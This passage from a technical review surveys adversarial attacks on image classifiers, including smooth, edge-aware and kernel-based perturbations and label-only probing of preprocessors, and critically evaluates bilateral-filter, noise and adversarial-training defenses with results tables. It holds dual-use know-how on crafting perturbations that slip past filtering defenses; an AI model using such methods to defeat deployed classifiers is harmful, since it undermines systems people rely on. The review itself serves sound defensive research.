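In step 3, the first sum penalizes differences between linked pixels, and the second keeps r close to z. β sets the strength of the smoothing. If each pixel has four equally weighted neighbors, then at β = 0.997, the value for ImageNet pictures, a checkerboard in z on a flat patch shrinks to about 0.15 percent of its original amplitude. Across a strong outline the weights are close to zero, so r can differ freely between the two sides. A bilateral filter computes its weights in much the same way.

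Zhang and colleagues used 1,000 ImageNet pictures. With full access to an unfiltered Inception V3, the smooth attack succeeded on 99 percent of the pictures the model classified correctly, with an average L2 size of 3.00. The plain Carlini-Wagner attack had the same success rate but an average size of 4.91. The smoothing in step 3 can be reversed, so some z exists for every possible r, and the method only changes which perturbations the search tends to reach. Zhang and colleagues had treated it as a constraint and were surprised that it made the perturbation smaller. The plain attack was also far from the smallest possible change, since an L2 version of PGD succeeded every time with an average size of 1.80.

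They then put a bilateral filter in front of the classifier. The attacker computed the perturbations on Inception V3 without knowing about the filter:

| Attack | Success behind the bilateral filter | L2 size |
|---|---|---|
| PGD | 100% | 5.14 |
| PGD with smoothing | 95% | 5.13 |
| Carlini-Wagner | 82% | 4.75 |
| Carlini-Wagner with smoothing | 68% | 2.91 |

The smooth Carlini-Wagner attack succeeded less often than the plain one, but its perturbations were also much smaller. The two PGD rows are a fairer comparison because their perturbations are almost equal in size, and smoothing gave no advantage there either. But the filter was mild, with a spatial width of 0.5 pixels and a range width of 0.2. By the bilateral formula, it leaves about 35 percent of an 8-level checkerboard on a flat patch, so even rough noise had a good chance of surviving. The test doesn't show whether smoothness would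 help against a stronger filter.

An adversarially trained Inception V3 was a much better defense under the same conditions. Plain PGD succeeded on 12 percent of images, and the smooth attacks succeeded on 1 percent with perturbations up to twice as large.

Zhang and colleagues checked how visible the perturbations were by subtracting a bilateral-filtered copy from each picture and amplifying the difference. In their examples, this revealed the patterns left by ordinary attacks but not those left by the smooth Carlini-Wagner attack. They did not run a study with viewers, and they note that a program might still find statistical traces.

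### Smooth perturbations that ignore the picture

Dabouei, Soleymani and colleagues (2019), in *SmoothFool*, made perturbations smooth everywhere, regardless of what the picture shows. Their method builds on DeepFool, which looks for the nearest point where the classifier changes its label:

1. Run DeepFool from the current image x to find a nearby image xₚ on the other side of the boundary between two labels.
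2. At xₚ, take the gradient of the new label's score and subtract the gradient of the old label's. The result, w, points straight across the boundary.
3. Blur w with a Gaussian kernel g, which gives g∗w.
4. Scale the blurred direction so that it would just reach the boundary if the boundary were flat: r = [wᵀ(xₚ − x) / wᵀ(g∗w)] · (g∗w).
5. If r pushes any pixel values out of the valid range, reduce it there and, using the same blur, around those pixels too. Cutting off the pixels one by one would create new sharp edges.
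6. Add r to the image. If the label hasn't changed, start again from the new image.

Blurring turns the direction away from the shortest path to the boundary, so the perturbation r has to be longer. If the angle between w and g∗w is 60 degrees, r is twice as long as the shortest perturbation.

With a Gaussian 2 pixels wide, SmoothFool fooled every tested classifier on more than 99.9 percent of the pictures it had classified correctly. Dabouei and colleagues write that the perturbations were only 1.8 times as large as DeepFool's. This matches their ImageNet results, where the L2 sizes averaged 0.35 to 0.58, but on CIFAR-10 the average was 1.60, about eight times DeepFool's and more than three times the usual budget.

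Dabouei and colleagues measured smoothness by blurring each perturbation with a Gaussian 1 pixel wide and comparing it with the unblurred version. For VGG16, an ImageNet classifier, the squared differences added up to 87 percent of the perturbation's sum of squares for DeepFool and 5 percent for SmoothFool. A light blur would therefore hardly affect SmoothFool's perturbations. However, they blurred the perturbations by themselves, and did not test the attack on a classifier protected by a guided, bilateral or median filter.

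SmoothFool still worked with blurs much wider than a filter window. On CIFAR-10, it fooled the classifier on half of the pictures with a Gaussian about 33 pixels wide, roughly the width of a picture. At that width, the perturbation is nearly a constant shift of each color channel, which none of the six filters compared earlier removes. Susceptibility varied by class. At a width of 100 pixels, one CIFAR-10 classifier mislabeled 52 percent of birds but only 6.5 percent of automobiles.

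Dabouei and colleagues tested three kinds of defense with a ResNet-18 classifier on CIFAR-10, using attacks that didn't take the defense into account. The table shows how often three of the defended systems gave a wrong label. Liao and colleagues developed the denoiser, and MagNet uses networks to move a picture closer to natural pictures.

| Defense | DeepFool | Repeated FGSM | SmoothFool, width 1 | SmoothFool, width 3 | SmoothFool, width 5 |
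|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training with PGD | 12.3% | 21.0% | 57.2% | 67.3% | 72.8% |
| Denoiser | 11.2% | 9.3% | 43.7% | 57.2% | 66.2% |
| MagNet | 8.9% | 10.7% | 46.4% | 65.5% | 52.6% |

Smoothness is probably only part of the reason these perturbations survive filtering. DeepFool's perturbations on this classifier averaged 0.21 in L2 size, and SmoothFool's grow with the width of the blur, so the smoother perturbations were also much larger. A comparison with rough noise of the same size would separate the effect of smoothness from that of size. Dabouei and colleagues argue that people notice smooth changes less and may take them for shadows, but they did not test this with viewers.

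The attacker's choice of budget also affects smoothness. Duhme, Eilers and Jiang (2026), in *Exploring Sparsity and Smoothness of Arbitrary ℓp Norms in Adversarial Attacks*, varied the norm used to limit the attack,

‖δ‖ₚ = (Σ |δᵢ|ᵖ)^(1/p)

from p = 1, the sum of absolute changes, to p = 2, the ordinary L2 size. They attacked nine classifiers on four sets of pictures and set each budget so that accuracy fell to a third of its original value. To measure smoothness, they recorded how much a Gaussian blur or another smoothing operation changed the perturbation.

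In the experiments by Duhme and colleagues, perturbations became smoother as p rose to about 1.4, after which their smoothness leveled off. Values of p between 1.3 and 1.5 gave the best balance between smoothness and sparsity (the concentration of most of the change on a few pixels). The smoothness score depends on the size of the perturbation as well as its shape, unlike the share of the total that Dabouei and colleagues used, so some of the rise may reflect smaller perturbations. Duhme and colleagues used smoothing only to measure perturbations and did not test whether smoother ones survive filtering better.

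### Changing edges and fine detail

Other attacks put the perturbation at outlines, where people are less likely to notice it. Bassett, Graves and Reilly (2020), in *Color and Edge-Aware Adversarial Image Perturbations*, used a Sobel filter to give each pixel a weight wᵢ, which is near 1 at an edge and near 0 in a flat area. They then limited the change at that pixel to a · wᵢ, where a sets the overall strength. Each step of the attack is

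δᵢ = a · wᵢ · gᵢ / ‖gᵢ‖

where gᵢ is the gradient at pixel i, with its sign chosen to make the wrong label more likely. They calculated the change in a color space where distances roughly match the differences people see.

The edge-aware attack fooled Inception V3 on 91 of 100 ImageNet pictures, both when any wrong label counted and when the target was "coffee mug". FGSM, applied repeatedly, succeeded on all 100. In a picture of a submarine, the edge-aware perturbation had nearly the same L2 size as FGSM's (3.77 against 3.82), but its absolute changes added up to 987, compared with 1,558 for FGSM, because it left most of the sky unchanged. Scores from a neural network that predicts how people rate picture quality changed less under the edge-aware attack than under the others. Bassett and colleagues did not test any filter. Their perturbations lie where the guided filter removes the least,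 but it is unknown how many would still fool a classifier after filtering.

Shamsabadi, Oh and Cavallaro (2020), in *EdgeFool*, built the attack around an edge-preserving filter. The filter, called L0 smoothing, flattens a picture by limiting how many neighboring pixels differ. For each picture, the attacker trains a small network as follows:

1. The network produces a smoothed version of the picture.
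2. Subtracting this version from the original gives the fine detail.
3. A fixed curve amplifies the detail in the lightness channel, leaving the other two color channels alone. Faint detail becomes almost four times as strong.
4. The attacker recombines the parts and classifies the result.
5. The network adjusts its weights to imitate the L0 filter and, at the same time, lower the correct label's score relative to the others.

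Training stops once the label is wrong and the smoothed version is close enough to the filter's output. The adversarial image looks sharpened, so the change can be large and visible without looking suspicious.

EdgeFool fooled ResNet-50 on 98.1 percent of 3,000 ImageNet pictures. Shamsabadi and colleagues also tested a detector like Xu and colleagues', again set to reject 5 percent of clean pictures. With a 3-by-3 median filter, it detected 13 percent of EdgeFool's pictures and 92 percent of the Carlini-Wagner attack's. With a 2-by-2 median filter, it detected 32 and 99 percent, respectively.

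An adversarial image can evade detection even when filtering removes its wrong label. In a later paper, *Semantically Adversarial Learnable Filters* (2020), Shamsabadi, Oh and Cavallaro found that a 3-by-3 median filter reduced EdgeFool's success rate to 43.3 percent. Many of its wrong labels probably had only a narrow lead, so filtering could undo them with a change in the classifier's output too small to trigger the detector. Before filtering, the correct label was still among ResNet-50's top five for 84 percent of EdgeFool's images.

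The later paper introduces FilterFool, which imitates several kinds of photo editing. An ordinary filter first enhances the picture's detail, brightens its dark areas or adjusts its overall brightness curve. A network then learns a perturbation that stays close to the filter's change but fools the classifier. The attack sorts ImageNet's 1,000 labels into 11 groups and pushes the classifier's prediction into a different group, to avoid trivial mistakes such as confusing two breeds of dog.

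FilterFool fooled ResNet-50 on at least 99.9 percent of pictures. The editing itself accounts for some of this, since ordinary nonlinear detail enhancement fooled the classifier on 29 percent. When 33 viewers compared FilterFool's pictures with ordinarily edited ones, they reported no difference in 83 percent of answers. They were judging whether the attack passes for normal editing, with the original shown alongside, so the result doesn't mean the change from the original is invisible.

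The next table shows how often attacks on ResNet-50 succeeded before and after median filtering. The attackers did not plan for the filter. SparseFool changes a few pixels a lot, and SemanticAdv shifts the hue and saturation of the whole picture by random amounts.

| Attack | No filter | 3-by-3 median | 5-by-5 median |
|---|---|---|---|
| SparseFool | 99.0% | 22.6% | 37.2% |
| DeepFool | 98.3% | 34.2% | 41.2% |
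| Repeated FGSM | 100% | 46.5% | 46.2% |
| EdgeFool | 98.1% | 43.3% | 49.0% |
| FilterFool, nonlinear detail | 100% | 48.5% | 52.0% |
| FilterFool, linear detail | 100% | 53.7% | 56.7% |
| FGSM aimed at the least likely label | 85.0% | 68.8% | 65.0% |
| SemanticAdv | 89.0% | 69.7% | 78.3% |

Some of these errors come from the filter rather than the attack. SparseFool's success rises from 22.6 to 37.2 percent as the median filter's window grows, although it should fall, because median filters remove isolated altered pixels especially well. The larger window presumably erases detail that the classifier needs. Without figures for filtered clean images, we can't tell how much of EdgeFool's 49 percent is also due to the filter.

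Shamsabadi and colleagues conclude that attacks based on a picture's content survive such defenses better than attacks that limit the size of the perturbation. For the median filter, the table supports this mainly for color shifts, which the filter barely affects. EdgeFool did no better than repeated FGSM against the 3-by-3 filter, and one-step FGSM beat every attack based on detail. The perturbations also differed in size, so the ranking reflects their strength as well as their shape.

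### Kernels that fool classifiers

Warnecke and Rieck (2026), in *Almost for Free*, reduced this kind of attack to a single small kernel. The attacker computes

x′ = x + k∗x

where k is a kernel of 3 by 3 or 5 by 5 weights for each color channel. To find k, the attacker needs a classifier's gradients and some sample pictures. After that, one pass of the kernel over any new picture produces the perturbation, with no further gradients or queries.

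Warnecke and Rieck started with the Sobel filter because maps of the pixels that matter most to a classifier often resemble edge maps. Subtracting a picture's Sobel edges fooled VGG-13, an ImageNet classifier, 27 percent of the time. A kernel learned from only 100 pictures raised this to 56 percent. For 3-by-3 kernels overall, they report success rates of 30 to 80 percent in one part of their paper and 45 to 94 percent in another.

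These perturbations are large. The main tests used a peak signal-to-noise ratio of 20 decibels, or a typical change of about 25 levels. Warnecke and Rieck call the changes hardly noticeable, but add that some blurring becomes visible at this strength. At 30 decibels, or about 8 levels, they describe the changes as imperceptible. At that strength, 39 percent of the successful attacks on ResNet-50 produced the same label, "window screen".

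One of the learned 3-by-3 kernels has negative weights at the center and corners and positive weights at the other four positions, and the nine weights sum to nearly zero. For the same brightness value, it responds about 60 times as strongly to a checkerboard as to a uniform patch, so the perturbation appears mostly in fine detail. The kernel's response to a checkerboard is negative, so adding a small amount of that response to the image weakens fine detail, whereas EdgeFool strengthens it.

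The kernels also worked on other classifiers. At 20 decibels, a kernel learned on Inception V3 was 86 percent as successful on VGG-13 as one learned on VGG-13 itself, and 69 percent as successful on ResNet-50 as one learned on ResNet-50. Warnecke and Rieck did not test any filter as a defense, so it is unknown whether a second filter would undo the effect of the first.

### Identifying the filter from labels alone

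Many attackers see only the label that a system returns. *Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks* (2017) introduced the Boundary Attack for this situation. It starts from a heavily perturbed picture that the system mislabels, then shrinks the perturbation while keeping the label wrong. The paper describes such attacks as more robust to simple defenses than attacks that use gradients or scores.

Preprocessing can still greatly increase the number of queries such an attack needs. Sitawarin, Tramèr and Carlini (2022), in *Preprocessors Matter!*, found that a single preprocessing step made the best label-only attacks up to seven times less effective than they were on the classifier alone. The attacker wastes queries on changes that the step makes the system ignore. If the system crops each picture, for example, changes near the border don't affect the label.

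Sitawarin and colleagues therefore identify the preprocessing before they attack. They find two nearly identical pictures that receive different labels, so that even a slight disturbance is likely to change one of the labels. They then guess a preprocessing step and alter both pictures in ways that this step would cancel completely. If the labels stay the same over repeated trials, the guess is probably right. This takes a few hundred queries, and an attack that accounts for the identified step is about as effective as an attack on the classifier without preprocessing.

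The method relies on changes that the preprocessing cancels completely. Cropping cancels many changes, and a median filter's output often stays the same when an extreme value in the window becomes more extreme. Guided and bilateral filters mostly weaken changes instead of canceling them, so they may be harder to identify this way, and the attacker would have fewer wasted queries to avoid.

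## Filters combined with noise and adversarial training

An attacker can craft perturbations that survive a filter, so several researchers have combined filters with other defenses. Adversarial training can teach the classifier to tolerate the perturbation that remains after filtering, and random noise makes the filtered picture harder for the attacker to predict. It is often hard to tell how much the filter contributes to these combined defenses.

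### Adversarial training behind a bilateral filter

Ratzlaff and Li adversarially trained BFNet, their classifier with a built-in bilateral filter, and compared it on CIFAR-10 with the network of Mądry and colleagues, which has the same design but no filter. The attacks had a budget of 8 levels:

| Network | Clean | FGSM | PGD, 20 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| BFNet | 87.1% | 55.2% | 50.4% |
| Mądry and colleagues | 87.3% | 56.1% | 45.6% |

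The filter appears to add nearly five points under PGD and nothing under FGSM. But the second row almost exactly matches the results Mądry and colleagues published, so Ratzlaff and Li probably copied it instead of training an unfiltered network themselves. Some of the difference may therefore come from how they trained BFNet.

On handwritten digits, BFNet was more accurate under PGD (98.0 percent) than under FGSM (95.5 percent), which is one of the usual signs of gradient masking. The unfiltered network was less accurate under PGD (93.2 percent) than under FGSM (95.6 percent), as expected. At least on digits, some of BFNet's advantage under PGD may not be real.

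The attack used in training mattered much more than the filter. A smaller BFNet that Ratzlaff and Li trained on FGSM examples kept 70.6 percent accuracy on CIFAR-10 under FGSM but only 12.2 percent under PGD. When they trained it on PGD examples instead, it kept 38.1 percent under PGD.

### Filtering inside the network

*Feature Denoising for Improving Adversarial Robustness* (Xie, Wu and colleagues, 2018) filtered the network's internal features instead of the pixels. Each layer of an image classifier produces feature maps, grids of numbers that show where in the picture the layer has detected some pattern. Xie and colleagues compared feature maps for clean and attacked photographs and found that those for attacked photographs showed strong activity in areas with nothing relevant. A small perturbation in the pixels had become large noise in the features.

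They added four "denoising blocks" to ResNet-152. Each block works as follows:

1. Filter the feature maps.
2. Pass the result through a 1-by-1 convolution, which mixes the maps at each position with weights that the network learns.
3. Add the result to the unfiltered maps, so that the network doesn't lose detail that the filter removed.

Xie and colleagues adversarially trained the whole network with a budget of 16 levels and attacked it with PGD, passing gradients through the filters. The best version used non-local means, which here averages features from the entire picture. It raised accuracy from 52.5 to 55.7 percent under 10 steps of PGD, and from 39.2 to 42.6 percent under 2,000 steps. It also raised the network's clean accuracy from 62.32 to 65.30 percent. The attacks had to aim for a randomly chosen wrong label, which is harder than causing any mistake, so an untargeted attack would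 probably have lowered accuracy further.

Xie and colleagues also tested blocks without a filter and blocks of ordinary layers, to check that the improvement didn't come merely from making the network larger. All the filters they tried (mean, median, bilateral and non-local means) did better than either under PGD. Even the plain mean helped, so preserving edges in the feature maps can't be the whole explanation.

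The filter alone was not enough, though. Without the 1-by-1 convolution, accuracy under 10-step PGD was 52.1 percent, slightly below that of the network with no blocks. Without step 3, training failed.

The small filters also gave no clear benefit against attackers who couldn't see the network. Xie and colleagues used the five best attacks from the 2017 competition at a budget of 32 levels, and counted a picture as correctly classified only if the network withstood all five:

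| Defense | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Winning denoiser from 2017 | 0.04% |
| Adversarially trained ResNet-152 | 43.1% |
| With four blocks, no filter | 44.1% |
| With four blocks, mean, median or bilateral filter | 43.6–44.4% |
| With four blocks, non-local means | 46.4% |
| With non-local means throughout the network | 49.5% |

The first row is Liao and colleagues' denoiser, which had won when scores were averaged over attacks. Most of the robustness in the other rows comes from adversarial training. Non-local means adds a few points, and the bilateral and median filters add essentially nothing. Kaiming He, who co-invented the guided filter, was one of the researchers, but they did not test it.

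### Noise, then repeated bilateral filtering

Stalder and colleagues returned to filtering pixels but added random noise first. For CIFAR-10, their preprocessor works like this:

1. Add an independent random number to every color value. The numbers come from a normal distribution with a mean of zero and a variance of 0.032, on a scale where pixel values run from 0 to 1. The standard deviation is about 46 of 255 levels, nearly six times the attacker's usual budget.
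2. Apply a bilateral filter with a 5-by-5 window and a range width of 0.1.
3. Apply more bilateral filters, each with a 3-by-3 window and a range width of 0.05. In the basic version, steps 2 and 3 make ten passes in all.

The spatial width is 10 pixels, far wider than either window, so the filter weights neighbors almost entirely by color. The same preprocessor runs on the classifier's input images during both training and use.

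The preprocessor takes very little computation. Ten filter passes need about 3.6 million arithmetic operations per image, whereas the smallest adversarially trained network that Stalder and colleagues used needs 1.7 billion.

### Why the two might complement each other

Stalder and colleagues give a geometric argument for combining noise with a filter. They treat each picture as a point in a space with one dimension per color value, surrounded by a ball whose radius r is the attacker's budget. The adversarial volume, Vₐ, is the volume of the region in the ball where a person would still label the pictures correctly but the network would not. They hold Vₐ fixed and consider which shape of this region would be worst for each defense.

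Suppose a filter leaves clean pictures unchanged and shrinks every perturbation to a fraction λ of its length (here λ is a property of the filter, not the guided filter's setting). An attacker who can move the picture by at most r can then move the filtered picture by at most λr, so the attack can succeed only if some misclassified point lies within λr of the clean picture. If λ is 0.2, misclassified points more than 0.2r away are out of reach.

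The shape that does this with the least volume is a thin filament. It can't be infinitely thin, because the boundary between two labels can bend only so sharply. If S is the smallest possible cross-section, an attack on the filtered network could succeed when

Vₐ > (1 − λ_min) · r · S

where λ_min is the smallest eigenvalue of the filter's Jacobian, meaning the share of a perturbation that survives in the direction the filter weakens most.

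Noise has the opposite weakness. It moves the attacked picture in a random direction, which will usually carry it out of a thin filament but may leave it inside a thick, compact region. The worst case for noise is therefore a ball of misclassified points centered on the attacked picture. Stalder and colleagues bound the attacker's chance of success by

1 − 2Φ(−ρ/σ)

where ρ is the radius of a ball with volume Vₐ, σ² is the noise variance added up over all dimensions, and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution.

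An attack that defeats both defenses would need a misclassified region with an arm long enough to get past the filter and an end thick enough to withstand the noise. If the region's volume is fixed, a longer arm leaves less volume for the end. Adversarial training should help further by reducing the total volume.

### Where the argument doesn't fit

Real filters don't shrink every perturbation, although the argument about filters assumes they do. A bilateral filter leaves a constant shift unchanged, and it can amplify a change in contrast at a faint edge. In a direction that the filter leaves unchanged, λ is 1, so (1 − λ)r is zero and the filter doesn't restrict the attacker.

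The formula doesn't show this because it uses λ_min, which corresponds to the direction in which the filter works best, while an attacker would look for the direction in which it works worst. The inequality describes an adversarial volume large enough for an attack even in the direction least favorable to the attacker, so a network whose volume is below that threshold isn't necessarily safe. An attack that concentrates on broad shifts of brightness may need far less volume.

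The noise is much larger than the perturbations that the argument about it considers. A CIFAR-10 picture has 3,072 color values, so noise with a variance of 0.032 in each has a typical L2 length of √(3,072 × 0.032), or about 9.9. The longest perturbation within an L∞ budget of 8/255 has an L2 length of about 1.7. The noise therefore carries the picture far outside the ball that the argument describes, and the shape of the misclassified region inside the ball is little guide to what happens outside it. Training on noisy pictures probably matters more, because a network that has learned to label pictures correctly despite changes of 46 levels may react less strongly to a change of 8.

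The theory also doesn't settle whether to filter before or after adding noise. Filtering afterward removes some of the noise, which should improve accuracy on clean images. But Stalder and colleagues calculate that filtering first might make the noise more effective against an attack.

### Tests on CIFAR-10

Stalder and colleagues tested the parts separately on EfficientNet-B0, a small network, without adversarial training. The attacks in the table had a budget of 0.03 (about 8/255) for L∞ and 0.51 for L2. The EoT attack took 50 steps and averaged gradients over two random draws at each step, while the ordinary L∞ and L2 attacks took ten steps.

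| Defense | Clean | FGSM | L∞ | L∞ with EoT | L2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74.5% | 3.5% | 0.2% | 0.2% | 1.3% |
| Bilateral filter | 69.0% | 10.0% | 1.0% | 1.2% | 11.9% |
| Noise | 68.5% | 22.8% | 25.5% | 12.0% | 49.6% |
| Filter, then noise | 67.5% | 30.8% | 28.1% | 15.1% | 54.1% |
| Noise, then filter | 67.9% | 33.9% | 36.5% | 18.9% | 58.5% |
| Noise, then filter (50 passes in use) | 67.4% | 43.9% | 47.3% | 30.8% | 65.1% |
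| Fast adversarial training | 71.0% | 43.7% | 48.1% | 40.3% | 58.6% |

Under the ordinary L∞ attack, the filter alone adds less than one point and the noise alone adds about 25, but together they add about 36. Stalder and colleagues call this a supralinear gain and take it as support for their theory. The combined gain under the EoT attack is also larger than the sum of the separate gains.

A simpler explanation is possible. Suppose a filter weakens every attack by a quarter. If the network behind it fails at a tenth of the attack budget, the filter makes no visible difference, because the remaining three-quarters is still far more than the attacker needs. If the network withstands the full attack on some pictures and barely fails on others, the same filter lets it classify the latter correctly. The gain would then be supralinear even if noise and filter worked against the same perturbations.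 Berdibekov's median filter, which helped only in front of adversarially trained classifiers, also fits this explanation.

The bilateral filter can remove noise despite its poor result. When Stalder and colleagues added random noise with a standard deviation of about 44 levels to the test pictures, the filter raised accuracy from 31.9 to 60.3 percent. An attack of 8 levels reduced the same filtered network's accuracy to 1.0 percent.

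The reported accuracy under the ordinary L∞ attack is probably too high. FGSM, a single-step attack, fooled the network with noise and a filter more often than the ten-step attack did. Noise can cause this by making each gradient unreliable. But FGSM also did better than the ten-step attack against fast adversarial training, a version of adversarial training that needs less computation and adds no randomness when the network is in use, so the ten-step attack was probably weak.

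The EoT column is a better guide, and there the basic combination keeps 18.9 percent instead of 36.5. Part of this drop comes from the EoT attack taking five times as many steps. Fast adversarial training has no noise to average over, yet it lost about 8 points between the two columns. The 50-pass preprocessor lost more than 16, so perhaps half of its loss comes from averaging over the noise. The attack used only two draws per step, and more might lower the figures further.

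Running the filter 50 times on a classifier trained with ten passes helped a good deal and reduced clean accuracy only slightly. Fast adversarial training still did nearly ten points better under EoT. The 50-pass filter did better under the L2 attack, which fast adversarial training had not prepared the network for.

Adding noise before filtering gave 36.5 percent accuracy under the ordinary L∞ attack, compared with 28.1 percent for filtering first. The order changed accuracy on clean images by less than half a point.

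### Larger pictures

Stalder and colleagues repeated the test on Imagenet10, a subset of ImageNet with ten classes and 1,300 pictures per class. The L∞ budget was about 4 levels:

| Defense | Clean | L∞ | L∞ with EoT |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87.9% | 10.9% | 11.5% |
| Bilateral filter | 86.7% | 27.0% | 28.1% |
| Noise | 87.4% | 38.2% | 36.1% |
| Noise, then filter | 86.6% | 37.9% | 37.1% |
| Filter, then noise | 85.5% | 39.8% | 39.1% |

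The filter alone helps much more here than on CIFAR-10, but adding it to noise makes hardly any difference, and the supralinear gain disappears. Stalder and colleagues suspect saturation, meaning that each method may already work well enough alone to leave the combination little to gain. However, accuracy under attack is still below 40 percent, compared with more than 85 percent on clean pictures, so there is plenty of room for improvement.

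The filter and noise settings may also help explain the different result. The first filter had a range width of 10. If pixel values ran from 0 to 1, as the budget implies, even black and white pixels would count as similar, and this pass would be almost a plain 5-by-5 average. The later passes used a range width of 0.5. In a gray picture, a neighbor 100 levels brighter than the center pixel would then get about 74 percent of the weight of a neighbor that matched it, so these filters preserve edges only weakly. The noise was also much stronger than on CIFAR-10, with a standard deviation of about 81 levels. The different result could come from the larger pictures, the smaller budget, the stronger noise or the nearly ordinary blur, and it is hard to say which.

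### TABPDA, an attack designed for the preprocessor

A general-purpose attack may fail against noise and repeated filtering for technical reasons, so Stalder and colleagues designed their own, called TABPDA ("true average" BPDA). It leaves out the noise and computes gradients on images that have only been through the bilateral filters. Because the noise has a mean of zero, the attack treats the filtered image as the preprocessor's average output. TABPDA therefore needs only one run per step, whereas EoT averages over many random runs.

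That would be correct for a plain blur, because the average of many blurred noisy pictures is the blurred clean picture. But with a bilateral filter, noise changes which pixels count as similar. If two neighboring pixels in a gray picture differ by 16 levels, a range kernel with a width of 0.1 gives each a weight of 0.82 in the other's average. After the noise, the average weight is only 0.36. TABPDA therefore prepares its perturbations for a filter that smooths more than the real one. Even with the right average picture, the loss on that picture would generally differ from the average loss over many noisy ones, and the attacker wants to raise the average loss.

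The Imagenet10 results suggest that TABPDA was also weak for other reasons. With no preprocessor to get around, the network's accuracy was 16.1 percent under TABPDA and 10.9 percent under the ordinary L∞ attack. With noise followed by filtering, accuracy was 39.0 percent under TABPDA and 37.1 percent under the EoT attack.

On adversarially trained networks, the preprocessor's advantage grew under most attacks as the budget rose beyond 8 levels. Under TABPDA, that notable advantage at larger budgets was missing. Stalder and colleagues think some of the apparent gain comes from gradient masking in the bilateral filter, which TABPDA avoids. Because the preprocessor still improved accuracy under TABPDA, they conclude that a substantial part of the gain is genuine. At the standard budget, the improvement was at least 5.5 points under every attack in that comparison. Some of the gain probably is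 genuine, but TABPDA can't show how much, because it does worse than a standard attack on an undefended network.

Two other works on random preprocessing support this caution. *On the Limitations of Stochastic Pre-processing Defenses* found that most such defenses lack enough randomness to withstand even standard PGD. Gao, Shumailov and colleagues (2022), in *Can stochastic pre-processing defenses protect your models?*, argue that we shouldn't expect random preprocessing to make a model more robust at all. Stalder and colleagues use unusually strong noise and train the network on it, so these findings may not apply to their defense.

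### Adding adversarial training

The strongest results come from putting the preprocessor in front of adversarially trained networks. Stalder and colleagues used WideResNets, convolutional networks in which "28-10" means 28 layers deep and ten times the standard width. They added millions of synthetic pictures from an image generator to the CIFAR-10 training set. In the next table, "20/80" means 20 filter passes in training and 80 in use. Stalder and colleagues took the rows marked "published" from earlier work.

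| Network | Filter passes | Clean | AutoAttack | AutoAttack with EoT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 28-4, short training | None | 87.44% | 58.28% | – |
| 28-4, short training | 10/50 | 86.32% | 67.24% | 62.36% |
| 28-10, short training | None | 88.96% | 61.60% | – |
| 28-10, short training | 20/80 | 88.24% | 69.60% | 67.2% |
| 28-10, long training | None | 90.12% | 64.40% | – |
| 28-10, long training | 20/80 | 90.52% | 73.08% | 70.9% |
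| 82-12, published | None | 93.04% | 71.41% | – |
| 82-12 | 20/100 | 90.12% | 74.32% | 73.00% |
| 94-16, published | None | 93.68% | 73.71% | – |

Stalder and colleagues report that their best result, 74.32 percent, is 0.6 points above the previous best, the published 94-16 network's 73.71 percent. But standard AutoAttack doesn't average over random draws, so the noise can spoil its gradients. Under the EoT version, which does average, their result is 73.00 percent. The 94-16 network has no randomness, so averaging would not change its 73.71 percent. The fair comparison is therefore between 73.00 and 73.71 percent, which puts the network with the preprocessor 0.7 points behind.

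A difference of 0.7 points is 70 of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images, and training took too much computation for Stalder and colleagues to measure how much results vary from run to run. Their network was about half the size of the leader's, and they used a third of the training passes and a sixth of the synthetic images. Nearly matching the leader under those conditions may be more useful than narrowly beating it would have been.

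Comparing similar networks gives a better estimate of what the preprocessor adds. With the 82-12 network, the gain under EoT is 1.6 points, but clean accuracy is almost three points lower. Stalder and colleagues attribute most of that loss to slight differences in training and to using a third as much synthetic data. With the 28-10 network and long training, the gain is 6.5 points with no loss of clean accuracy.

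That larger gain depends on a weak baseline. RobustBench lists a 28-10 network, trained with the same amount of synthetic data, that reaches 67.31 percent under AutoAttack and 92.44 percent on clean pictures. Stalder and colleagues' own version reached only 64.40 percent under AutoAttack, and they could not find out why. Compared with the published network, the preprocessor adds 3.6 points under AutoAttack and lowers clean accuracy by nearly two points. They suggest their results might also improve if they used the original code exactly.

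The gain seems to shrink as training gets longer and networks get larger. Stalder and colleagues fitted a line to robust accuracy against the logarithm of training computation, once for their networks and once for earlier ones. By these fits, the preprocessor reduces the computation needed to reach 65 percent robust accuracy about fivefold, but less than threefold for 74 percent. The fits use standard AutoAttack, so the true reductions are probably smaller. Stalder and colleagues suggest, as one explanation, that a large network with enough training learns to do something similar to the preprocessor by itself.

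They also propose improving the training by replacing PGD with TABPDA, which needs about as much computation. If the bilateral filter masks gradients, PGD will miss some of the adversarial examples the network should learn from.

### The leaderboard and newer results

Stalder and colleagues report in their abstract that their method ranks second on AutoAttack and third overall. Both rankings depend on an entry called MeanSparse, which takes the 94-16 network and removes small deviations of its internal features from their average. MeanSparse scores 75.28 percent under AutoAttack, ahead of their 74.32 percent. But an attack that used BPDA to get around the added step lowered MeanSparse to 73.10 percent, and in April 2026 RobustBench ranked it second, behind the unmodified 94-16 network. Stalder and colleagues' overall score of 73.00 percent would come third.

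Like the bilateral preprocessor, MeanSparse suppresses small variations that the attacker might use, but it does so inside the network. A tailored attack showed that AutoAttack had overestimated MeanSparse's robustness by more than two points. An attack tailored to the bilateral preprocessor might lower its score too.

The preprocessor isn't on the RobustBench leaderboard, and its noise would normally disqualify it, because entries are supposed to have no randomness. According to Bunzel, as of July 2026 the leaderboard's newest models for CIFAR-10 at 8/255 dated from 2024, so the leaderboard isn't a complete record of the best results.

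One result missing from the April list is higher than all of these. In *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness*, Wu, Song and colleagues adversarially trained a vision transformer, a network that uses a mechanism called attention to relate distant parts of a picture. Without a filter or noise, it reached 74.97 percent under AutoAttack and 95.76 percent on clean pictures. Its robust accuracy was about two points higher than that of the best network of Stalder and colleagues under EoT, and its clean accuracy was more than five points higher, but it trained for over three times as many passes through the data.

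Xie and colleagues note that the filter that worked best inside their network, a version of non-local means, is equivalent to the attention used in transformers. A vision transformer therefore already contains something like this filter. Stalder and colleagues propose trying their preprocessor on vision transformers, but have tested it only on convolutional networks.

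## Filtering out protective noise

Protective perturbations reverse the roles in classifier defense, where the attacker adds the perturbation and the defender filters it out. An artist, or a person in a photograph, adds noise to a picture before publishing it, and someone who wants to imitate or edit the picture tries to filter the noise out, as users of AdverseCleaner do.

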